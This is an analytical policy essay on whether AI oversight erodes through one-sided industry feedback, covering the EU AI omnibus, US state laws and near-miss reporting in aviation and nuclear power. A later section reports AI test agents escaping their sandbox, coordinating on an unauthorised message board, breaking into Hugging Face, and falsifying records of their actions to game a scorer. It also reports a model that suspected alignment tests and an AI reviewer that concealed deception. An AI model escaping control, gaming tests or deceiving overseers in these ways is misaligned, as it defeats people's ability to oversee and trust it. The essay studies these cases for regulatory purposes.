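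R Street gives no example of a leading AI company that obtained a safety rule and used it to drive out a rival. Other researchers worry more about the opposite result. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that put too much emphasis on some goals. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about AI policy from 2023 to 2025. But the experts' concerns don't show what industry influence has led to, and a search of articles would probably miss a start-up that never launched because of a rule.

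R Street prefers private arrangements, such as industry standards and insurance. But a standards body funded by large companies might hear no more from small developers than a government agency does.

### Four conditions that predict the direction

Regulators are more likely to err towards strictness when a product's harm is visible, quick and easy to trace. Victims' families can then name the product and the official who approved it, while the people who would have benefited from a rejected product remain unknown. If the harm comes decades later and has many possible causes, only the firms that pay to comply with a rule have something specific to report.

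The direction of the asymmetry also depends on whether a product needs approval before anyone can sell it. If it does, an official can keep it off the market by doing nothing, whereas doing nothing about a product already in use leaves it there. Similarly, a lack of evidence keeps a product out when the company must prove that it is safe, but keeps the rule weak when the agency must prove harm.

Finally, firms that all oppose a rule can argue against it together. But if some firms gain from the rule, the agency will hear from both sides of the industry, or perhaps mostly from firms that want it to be stricter.

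New medicines and chemicals in workplace air differ on all four:

| Condition | New medicines | Chemicals in workplace air |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm visible, quick and traceable? | Often | Seldom, especially for cancers |
| Does the agency approve in advance? | Yes | Generally not |
| Who has to produce the evidence? | The company | The agency |
| Do firms agree? | Not about a rival's drug | Mostly, against stricter limits |
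| Predicted error | Too strict | Too lax |

OSHA's outdated exposure limits fit the prediction well. In 1989 the agency did try to tighten or introduce limits for more than 300 substances at once. A federal appeals court threw out the rule in 1992, largely because the agency hadn't shown a significant risk for each substance. The fourth condition fits less well, since the large companies with stricter limits of their own might gain from a law that held smaller rivals to the same limits.

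For medicines, the prediction fits drugs for the deadliest diseases but not drugs for the five common diseases where the usual standard appears too lax. Comparing two industries also can't show which of the four conditions matters most, because all four point the same way in each industry. Comparing decisions by one agency would be more informative. Carpenter said in 2010 that the FDA had, until recently, put less emphasis on safety once a drug was on sale. At that stage its staff have to act to remove a drug, whereas before approval they can keep it off the market by waiting.

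The painkiller Vioxx helps separate the conditions further. The FDA approved it in 1999 on evidence from its maker, Merck, so the second and third conditions both favoured caution. But Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are already common among older people, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. Millions of people took it before Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a clinical trial had compared the drug with a placebo.

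## Is AI oversight being worn down by one-sided feedback?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, grades students or helps decide who gets public services. Suppliers must, for example, manage the systems' risks and make sure the systems are accurate enough. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them came into force six days earlier.

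Job applicants are a good example of diffuse beneficiaries. If a biased program ranks a woman's application too low, she gets the same polite rejection as any other unsuccessful applicant. If the AI Act makes the supplier fix the program, she gets an interview but doesn't know that a law helped her, while the supplier knows what it spent on lawyers and tests.

### What the EU changed in July 2026

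*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), better known as the AI omnibus, delays the start of most duties for high-risk AI by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI safety components in products with their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

The omnibus also narrows some duties. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), AI that only assists users or improves performance will no longer automatically count as a safety component. Firms that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized get some of the same relief as smaller ones, including simpler paperwork.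 But the omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office more systems to supervise and bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

Apart from those last two measures, the changes are mostly delays and reductions in scope, two forms that erosion can take. One-sided feedback could explain them if the European Commission, which drafted the omnibus, heard much more about the Act's costs than its benefits and this shaped the draft.

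### Who answered the Commission's questions

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the draft, reports who replied to its consultations. The main call for evidence ran for four weeks in September and October 2025 and covered several digital laws, including those on privacy and cookie banners. An earlier consultation, from April to June, was only about AI.

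| Who replied | Call for evidence on digital laws (512 replies) | Consultation on AI (230 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 63% | 57% |
| Charities and campaign groups, consumer organisations and trade unions | 13% | 8% |
| Individual citizens | 10% | 19% |
| Universities and research institutes | 4% | 7% |
| Public authorities | 4% | 4% |
| Others | 7% | 6% |

Consumer organisations sent about eight of the 512 replies and one of the 230. The shares sent by businesses are close to the 57 per cent that Yackee and Yackee found for little-known American rules, although AI is a well-known subject.

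The Commission also held a "reality check" on the AI Act in September 2025, with ten participants from business and two civil society organisations. It asked them how they were preparing for the high-risk duties, how they were coping with the rules already in force, and how much staff time and money this took. The published summary lists nine estimates of cost or staffing and none of harm. While preparing the wider package of digital laws, officials held separate meetings with 45 organisations, at least five of which were consumer or digital rights groups.

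Part of the imbalance came from how the Commission gathered evidence. It ran a panel for small firms, which 106 of them answered, and surveyed companies that had promised to comply with parts of the AI Act early. It had good reasons for both, since small firms rarely track EU law closely and almost nobody besides these companies had experience of complying. But its list of consultations includes no similar exercise for job applicants, students or benefit claimants.

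Organisations that speak for these people did object. Almost all the non-governmental organisations that answered the call for evidence opposed a delay, warning that it would discourage companies from investing in compliance. A week before the Commission published its plans, 127 organisations condemned them in a letter, according to Agence Europe's news report *Digital Omnibus*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that the EU's data protection authorities later criticised parts of the draft too.

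The Commission therefore knew that many groups thought the delay was harmful, but it had no estimate of the harm to compare with the cost to firms.

### €204 million against a paragraph

The Commission estimated that postponing the high-risk duties would save companies between €68 million and €204 million a year. The estimate depends on technical standards, which turn a general duty such as "be accurate" into specific steps. A firm that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. European standards bodies had not finished the standards for high-risk AI, so without the delay, firms would have had to work out the details themselves.

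In 2021 the Commission had estimated that, with standards, the duties would cost suppliers at most €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. It now added the extra cost of doing without standards:

saving per year = 34% × (€100–500 million + €100 million) = €68–204 million

The 34 per cent comes from the survey of companies that had promised to comply early. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80 per cent without standards, 13 per cent expected a rise of 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent a rise of 20 to 50 per cent. The others gave no figure. The survey had 44 responses, but the exact percentages imply that only 15 or 30 firms answered this question.

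The average of 34 per cent can be reproduced by assigning 80, 65 and 35 per cent to the three groups and counting firms that gave no figure as zero. Excluding those firms, the average would be about 57 per cent. So the Commission chose a fairly low number from a very small sample.

The Commission was also cautious with other figures from industry, evidently aware that firms' answers could be misleading. Participants in the reality check put the cost of compliance at €100,000 or more for each high-risk system, but the Commission kept its 2021 estimate as the baseline, which was at most about €10,000 for a company with standard procedures. More than a quarter of the surveyed firms reported extra staff training costs above €10,000 a year, but the Commission assumed an average of €1,000, partly because large firms were overrepresented in the survey.

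They had nothing similar to adjust on the other side. The working document acknowledges that a delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination, but calls this proportionate because the alternative might be unworkable or extremely costly rules. It expects no change in the Act's effect on safety because the amendments leave the substance of the duties alone. This isn't convincing, since a duty that begins a year late can't prevent harm during that year, though existing product safety laws still apply.

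The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". Niestadt notes that not all stakeholders agreed and that the consultations were quite brief. The European Ombudsman's finding of maladministration in November 2025 concerned earlier proposals. In *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for EU governments, the Commission promised €5 billion in savings by 2029 from the wider package but gave no figure for lost protection.

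A rough comparison of the delay's savings and harms was possible. Over 16 months, the Commission's estimated saving comes to about €91–272 million. Suppose each person wrongly rejected by a biased hiring system loses €5,000. The delay would then do more harm than good if the duties would otherwise have prevented more than about 18,000 to 54,000 such rejections across the EU. The threshold should be higher, because firms also put off their ordinary compliance costs. Nobody knows how many rejections the duties would have prevented, but experts on hiring could at least have said whether 50,000 was plausible.

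The missing estimate matters even more for a small item in the Commission's table of savings. A supplier can decide for itself that a system used in a high-risk field isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow task. The Act requires the supplier to register that decision in a public EU database, so that outsiders can see who has claimed an exemption. The Commission proposed to drop this requirement. It estimated that registering takes two and a half hours and costs €100, and that at most 1,485 companies would have to do it, for a total of €148,500 a year.

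If each wrongful rejection costs €5,000, one wrongly exempted hiring system would cancel the whole year's saving by wrongly rejecting 30 people. The register might catch no such systems, and then even €100 per company would be wasted. But the Commission argued that exempted systems pose no significant risk, which is true only if suppliers classify them correctly, and the register helps outsiders check that.

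### Lobbying papers and late standards

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's draft with papers that companies and trade associations had sent to governments. The two campaign groups conclude that the Commission adopted key requests from large technology companies. They also report that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. These figures cover lobbying on all digital laws, so they don't show how much was spent on the AI Act.

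The groups found close matches. CCIA and DigitalEurope, two trade associations, had both asked for the high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after standards were ready. DigitalEurope and a third association, Dot Europe, had asked for less registration. But a comparison that looks for matches will find the requests that succeeded, and a match doesn't show which side had the idea first. It is more informative to follow each request through to the final law:

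| Subject | What industry groups or firms wanted | Commission's draft, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Start at least 12 months after standards are ready | Start 6 or 12 months after standards or similar help are ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028 | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Registering exempted systems | No registration | No registration | Registration with less information |
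| Staff training in AI | Support for the Commission's change | Governments encourage it, and firms have no duty | A weaker duty for firms |
| AI in machinery | Leave it to the industry's own safety laws | No such change | Left to machinery safety law |
| The Act as a whole | A pause (Meta) | No general pause | No general pause |

Industry groups got much of what they wanted from the Commission but later lost some of it. In the final law's preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Consumer groups, doctors and data protection authorities had argued for keeping registration, and their objections may well be why it was kept. During the negotiations, however, the industry won a concession on machinery that wasn't in the Commission's draft.

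The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, a web page that collects companies' replies to criticism, lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft. DigitalEurope (2026) did reply, and denied that it represents only or mainly large technology companies.

The industry had a good case for delay. Many EU countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Some high-risk systems need an outside inspection before they go on sale, and the Commission expected a shortage of approved inspectors. A firm that can't find out how to comply may hold back a useful product, and a large company with its own lawyers will cope with the uncertainty better than a start-up. The European Economic and Social Committee, which includes trade unions as well as employers, supported matching the deadlines to the standards.

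According to the European Commission, many small firms had asked for guidance, simpler procedures and subsidised inspections rather than legal changes. If the Commission had been able to provide these quickly, it might have needed a shorter delay.

Late standards explain the postponement of the high-risk duties fairly well, but they explain the fixed start dates less well. The Commission's draft would have let the duties start earlier if the standards had arrived early. Legislators chose the certainty of fixed dates, which helps firms plan but means the protection will start late even if everything else is ready.

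Late standards don't explain the other changes, because a firm doesn't need an official standard to train its staff or fill in a two-hour form. The record suggests that complaints about the burden led to these changes. The preamble justifies the weaker training duty by citing "experience shared by stakeholders" and data on costs for smaller firms, which is unusually direct evidence that feedback changed a rule. The change may still have been right. More than half of the surveyed companies said they had spent extra money because they couldn't tell what the duty required, and the Commission thought the duty wasn't achieving its aim anyway.

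### A ban for victims who know who they are

The omnibus bans AI systems that make sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably be made to do it, unless the supplier has taken reasonable precautions. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

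The Commission's draft of November 2025 had no such ban. Legislators added it after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Users had got Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real women. *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, quotes the two members who steered the law through Parliament. Michael McNamara said that such apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women", and Arba Kokalari told entrepreneurs that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

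In a single law, legislators acted quickly against one harm and postponed protection from another. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself knows that someone has harmed her and can often tell how they made it, whereas a woman whom a hiring program ranked too low doesn't know that she was harmed or how. This fits the theory's prediction that legislators tighten rules when victims are visible and relax them when they aren't.

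The difference has simpler explanations, however. The ban needed no long technical standard, and it costs most companies little. Hardly any respectable business wants to defend an app that makes fake nudes of people, whereas thousands of firms sell or use hiring software. The ban might have passed easily even if the victims had been hard to identify.

The registration duty helps a little to distinguish between these explanations, because it is cheap but protects people who will never know it helped them. If hidden victims were the decisive factor, legislators would have been expected to drop the duty, as the Commission proposed, but they kept it. Cost and controversy may therefore have mattered more than whether victims were visible, at least once organised groups had drawn attention to the issue.

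### Washington asks what is in the way

In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public to name federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" the development or use of AI. It didn't ask which rules had prevented harm, though a patients' group, for example, could still write in to defend a rule on medical software. Because the office asked for complaints, the replies would be a poor guide to the overall value of the rules, whoever sent them.

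Firms' complaints could still be a good guide to particular mistakes. Many federal rules, such as the requirement for a brake pedal in a car that nobody drives, assume that a person is doing the work. Officials who want to find such rules have to ask the firms that run into them. The risk is that an agency treats the list of complaints as a list of rules to repeal, without separately checking what each rule does.

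The federal order on crash reports for automated vehicles shows how an agency can cut reporting even when it doesn't hear mainly from critics. When NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025, it gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. It also stopped requiring crash reports for cars with driver assistance when towing was the only sign that the crash was serious. Most later comments on the order supported it, but NHTSA still declined to require reports of near misses, for which it could estimate the hours of work but not the benefit.

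### Colorado's law and the federal push against state rules

In May 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. Like the EU's high-risk duties, it covered decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025, technology companies, consumer advocates and legislators failed to agree on changes, partly because they disagreed about who should be liable when a system discriminates. The legislature then postponed the start date to the end of June 2026.

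Legislators heard from both sides in those talks, but the outcome suited the firms better. When talks stall and a law that has not yet taken effect is delayed, companies can carry on as before. The people it might have protected cannot point to a protection they lost, because they never had it.

A delay also makes the law harder to defend later. Researchers can compare injuries before and after the mixer rule, but they can't do that for a rule that has never applied. Its supporters can only forecast its benefits, while firms that have prepared for it can already show what they spent. The Commission faced a version of this problem with the AI Act, but it also lacked reliable figures for the Act's cost and relied on surveys and old estimates.

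The largest threat to state AI laws is federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. Technology companies argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, which is a reasonable concern for a product sold in every state. In 2025, members of Congress who agreed tried to block states from enforcing their AI laws for up to ten years. Governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups objected, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

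President Trump then tried another route, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He criticised Colorado's law in particular in the order. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and both give opponents a chance to be heard.

The Senate vote fits the theory poorly. A compact industry should have been able to win a blanket ban on state laws against a scattered public, yet the Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously. State officials were probably the reason, because they had their own powers to defend and could act without millions of residents having to organise. State regulators played a similar part in the EPA's air pollution rules. Senators could also easily picture the parents who blamed chatbots or social media for harm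 to their children, just as the child in the rear-view camera case had been easy to picture.

### What insiders worried about in 2024

The interviews in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* took place before all of these decisions. The researchers asked 17 AI policy experts how industry might gain too much influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (shaping which questions policymakers consider), thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information.

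Agenda-setting fits the later events well. The Commission asked in its consultations how to simplify digital laws, and the White House asked what was hindering AI. Someone who thought the rules were too weak could reply to either, but the reply would seem off topic. But officials chose both questions, and the interviews can't show whether companies had persuaded them to. The interviews record what a small group of specialists feared in 2024, when Europe's AI Act was new and hardly any of it applied.

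### Better explanations than silence?

Governments may relax AI rules because they want to win a race. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and officials in Washington and Brussels worry about falling behind China. An official with this worry might know exactly what a rule prevents and still relax it, because she thinks slower progress would be worse. Better information about prevented harm would change her mind only if the harm were very large.

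The EU's omnibus looks more like a programme to cut red tape than a response to competition. Its changes mostly concern ordinary business software, paperwork and training, and the Commission has a target of cutting recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion by the end of its term in 2029. If competition were the main reason, the omnibus should have loosened the rules for the most capable AI models, since those matter most in a race. Several large companies did ask the Commission to change the threshold at which a model counts as posing a "systemic risk" and faces extra duties, but White & Case's list of changes doesn't include this. The omnibus also gives the AI Office more power over systems built on these models. Competition is a more convincing explanation in the United States, where the administration has opposed most state AI laws.

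Poor drafting is another possibility. The AI Act required firms to ensure a "sufficient" understanding of AI among their staff but didn't define "sufficient". Its definition of a safety component was so vague that suppliers couldn't tell whether a convenience feature in a machine was high-risk. Complaints about such rules are useful, like the baker's letter about flour dust. When a regulator clarifies a vague rule, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the rule has been weakened until the first disputes arise.

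The broadest objection is that AI rules are increasing. The AI Act is new, and even in its weaker form, companies face more requirements under it than they did in 2023. California's law on the largest AI developers has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. These laws passed despite objections from parts of the industry. More laws don't necessarily mean more protection, but governments are still writing the first rules for AI, so it would be odd to say that oversight is simply wearing down.

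The public also cares about AI regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58 per cent of American adults worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent that it would go too far. Like the surveys on disaster prevention, this one shows a general preference. An official can't learn from it whether people would want a particular register or training duty if they knew what it cost, and most people will never hear of either.

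People do act when AI affects them visibly. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to a count by the broadcaster CNBC. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These voters are well placed to organise because they live near the sites and can see the buildings. Their success is weak evidence about support for safety rules on the software inside, but it shows that AI companies can lose to local residents who know what they have at stake.

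In the EU, late standards best explain the main delay, while complaints about cost clearly contributed to several smaller changes. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the standards are ready by the end of 2027, firms will no longer have that reason to wait, and legislators will need a different justification to postpone the high-risk duties again. By then, the Commission could have collected the figures on wrongful rejections that it didn't have in 2025.

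## How can an AI overseer learn about harms that have not happened?

An overseer can learn about a common harm by counting cases, as the European Commission could with wrongful job rejections. But the worst accidents feared from AI are rare or have never happened, so an overseer may have nothing to count until it is too late. Aviation and nuclear regulators faced this problem decades ago, and they now collect evidence from near misses. Some new AI laws try to do something similar.

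### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. United Airlines had already reported an incident that foreshadowed the crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, said it hadn't known what to do with the information, according to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners.

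The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and ground staff report anything they did or saw that they think made flying less safe. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes names and other identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration may not ask who was involved, and NASA may not disclose this to the agency.

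According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule normally avoids a penalty if she reports it within ten days and the FAA hasn't found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Without this protection, a pilot who strayed from her assigned altitude would do best to keep quiet.

NASA had received more than a million reports by 2012, and in 2017 it received 94,302, or more than 1,800 a week. AOPA says the reports led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from chatting or doing unnecessary tasks at critical moments such as landing.

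Because people choose whether to report, NASA can't tell from the reports how often a mistake happens. If reports of near-collisions double, flying may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have become more willing to report. Before the Walkerton outbreak, reports of unsafe water fell because laboratories had stopped sending them. Voluntary reports are better for discovering problems and their causes than for measuring how often they occur.

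### Twelve precursors a year

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how likely near misses at nuclear plants were to become serious accidents. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, although outside reviewers had recommended the idea the year before. Analysts take a real event, such as a failed pump, and estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too. The NRC counts the event as a precursor if the chance of severe damage to the reactor core was at least one in a million.

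Suppose an event knocks out a reactor's normal cooling and leaves two independent backup systems, each of which fails one time in ten. The chance that both fail is 1 per cent. If a country's reactors have twelve such events a year, then:

expected accidents per year = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12

A 1 per cent chance of an accident each month means an average of one about every eight years, even if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through ten years without an accident is 0.99 to the power of 120, or about 30 per cent, so an accident-free decade would not be surprising.

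Counting the near misses doesn't make ten years without an accident stronger evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 120 precursors without an accident rule out only a risk above about 2.5 per cent per precursor, which gives the same upper limit on the yearly risk as the ten accident-free years alone. The useful new information is the 1 per cent, because engineers can estimate it separately. They can start a backup pump thousands of times to see how often it fails, without endangering anyone.

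The forecast is only as accurate as that estimate. If the true risk per precursor were 0.1 per cent, the country should expect an accident every 83 years, and if it were 5 per cent, one every 20 months. The engineers could also be wrong to treat the backups as independent, since one flood might disable both.

Most reported events turn out to be minor. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports from plant operators in 2024. NRC staff dismissed 141 after a first look and analysed the other 24. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* (Union of Concerned Scientists) covers 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005. Only 262 passed the one-in-a-million threshold for risk of core damage, and three of those carried a risk above 10 per cent. Those three account for at least a third of the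 estimated risk from all 262, even if every other event was as dangerous as its category allowed. A regulator can therefore learn a lot by finding the few worst events and studying them closely.

### What AI developers have to report

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some deception by a model | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
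| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | A serious incident, such as a death or major disruption of infrastructure | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems, most duties from December 2027 | The same | Normally 15 days, less for the gravest cases | The national authority |

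SB 53's reporting rules mainly cover harm that has already happened. Developers must report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, if it results in death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California State Assembly's summary. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also covers one kind of near miss. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They don't have to report deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

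If there is an immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The exemption may make developers more candid, and it keeps useful details from attackers, but it also stops outsiders from checking what the state did with a report. From 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary without names.

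Large developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. These could reveal a danger before it does any harm, though the developer decides what to assess. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group ARI, points out that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is also based on harm, but it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a biased hiring program could count. However, the supplier can report only the bias it knows about, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to alert the supplier.

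### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its AI models could hack. It ran them as agents, which used software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but hundreds of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI invited staff from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Flaws in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

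OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving each other notes in a shared software store in May, and an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI later established that its agents had done this. The company took the store offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July.

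OpenAI's staff noticed three precursors in less than seven weeks. They responded seriously to the last one, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't realise how significant the message board was. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of the signals. An analyst who had compared the notes, the alert and the crash might have seen that agents kept finding ways round the same controls. That looks easier now than it would have at the time, though, because a large research laboratory probably gets many alerts that come to nothing.

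Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

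California's new law, SB 53, didn't require any of this. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. The investigators found that agents had experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, which sounds like the deception the law covers. But the agents did this during an evaluation, and mainly because they wrongly believed an automatic scorer would read the records.

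### What followed

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose such hacks. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. OpenAI didn't support the law until after the governor signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Critics thought the request was convenient, because OpenAI could advertise how capable its unreleased models were and take credit for restraining them. The extension would still close the gap that the July incident exposed.

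In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He has also signed a law that creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*).

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards and had misrepresented how safely it worked. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state claims that the company admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but had made only 27 of these cases public. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

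The quick response fits the pattern of the EU's ban on fake nudes, since Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and could say so. But Hugging Face is a technology company with security staff and a well-known chief executive. If the agents had broken into a small charity's server, the charity might never have noticed.

### Investigators who need an invitation

Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from the METR and Redwood investigation, which OpenAI had no legal duty to allow. The investigators had about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. They had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out.

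OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The scope excluded how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and what it planned to change. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

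The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. For this they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had also misled them in ways they didn't notice.

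Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions. The FAA also has to avoid discouraging reports, so it promises reporters limited immunity. But the US agency that investigates air crashes doesn't depend on an airline's goodwill, because it has a legal right to the evidence.

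Voluntary access was fast, however. The investigators arrived eight days after OpenAI's announcement and published their findings within six weeks of it, well before the state served its first subpoena. A legal right of access would make investigations more independent, but it might make companies' lawyers more cautious about what staff say.

Companies also control what the public sees. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, but redacted parts of the published version. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a laboratory's methods or safeguards could help a less careful competitor or an attacker. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about the redacted parts.

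Outside reviewers can challenge what companies show them. In its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR judged that this section of another Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and the way the survey framed its questions. METR also noted that Anthropic published only a summary of the survey's results, and that the report relied on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see.

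A regulator could see such evidence without making it public. California's Office of Emergency Services already has a confidential channel for risk assessments, but developers only have to send summaries.

### Audits, tests and insiders

Illinois will require large AI developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first American state to require them. An auditor who can read internal logs might find precursors that no law requires a company to report, such as the alert of 27 June. But OpenAI's agents went from leaving notes to attacking another company in about two months, so a yearly audit could easily come too late. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan will also miss any danger that the plan leaves out.

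Capability tests can reveal a danger before anything has gone wrong. A developer gives a model difficult tasks, such as finding a security flaw, and counts how many it completes. While running a test of this kind in July, OpenAI also found out how far agents would go to get a good score, which the test wasn't meant to measure.

A test of what a model can do is a poor guide to what it will do outside tests, especially if it can recognise a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results don't show that it will behave well in ordinary use. Evaluators could check for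 this by comparing the results with records of real use, but normally only the company and its customers have those records.

Employees often know about a problem long before a regulator does. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer who trains models and happens to see a strange message board might not qualify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the danger must threaten at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that the law doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation. In aviation, by contrast, a mechanic or a flight attendant can report anything that seemed unsafe.

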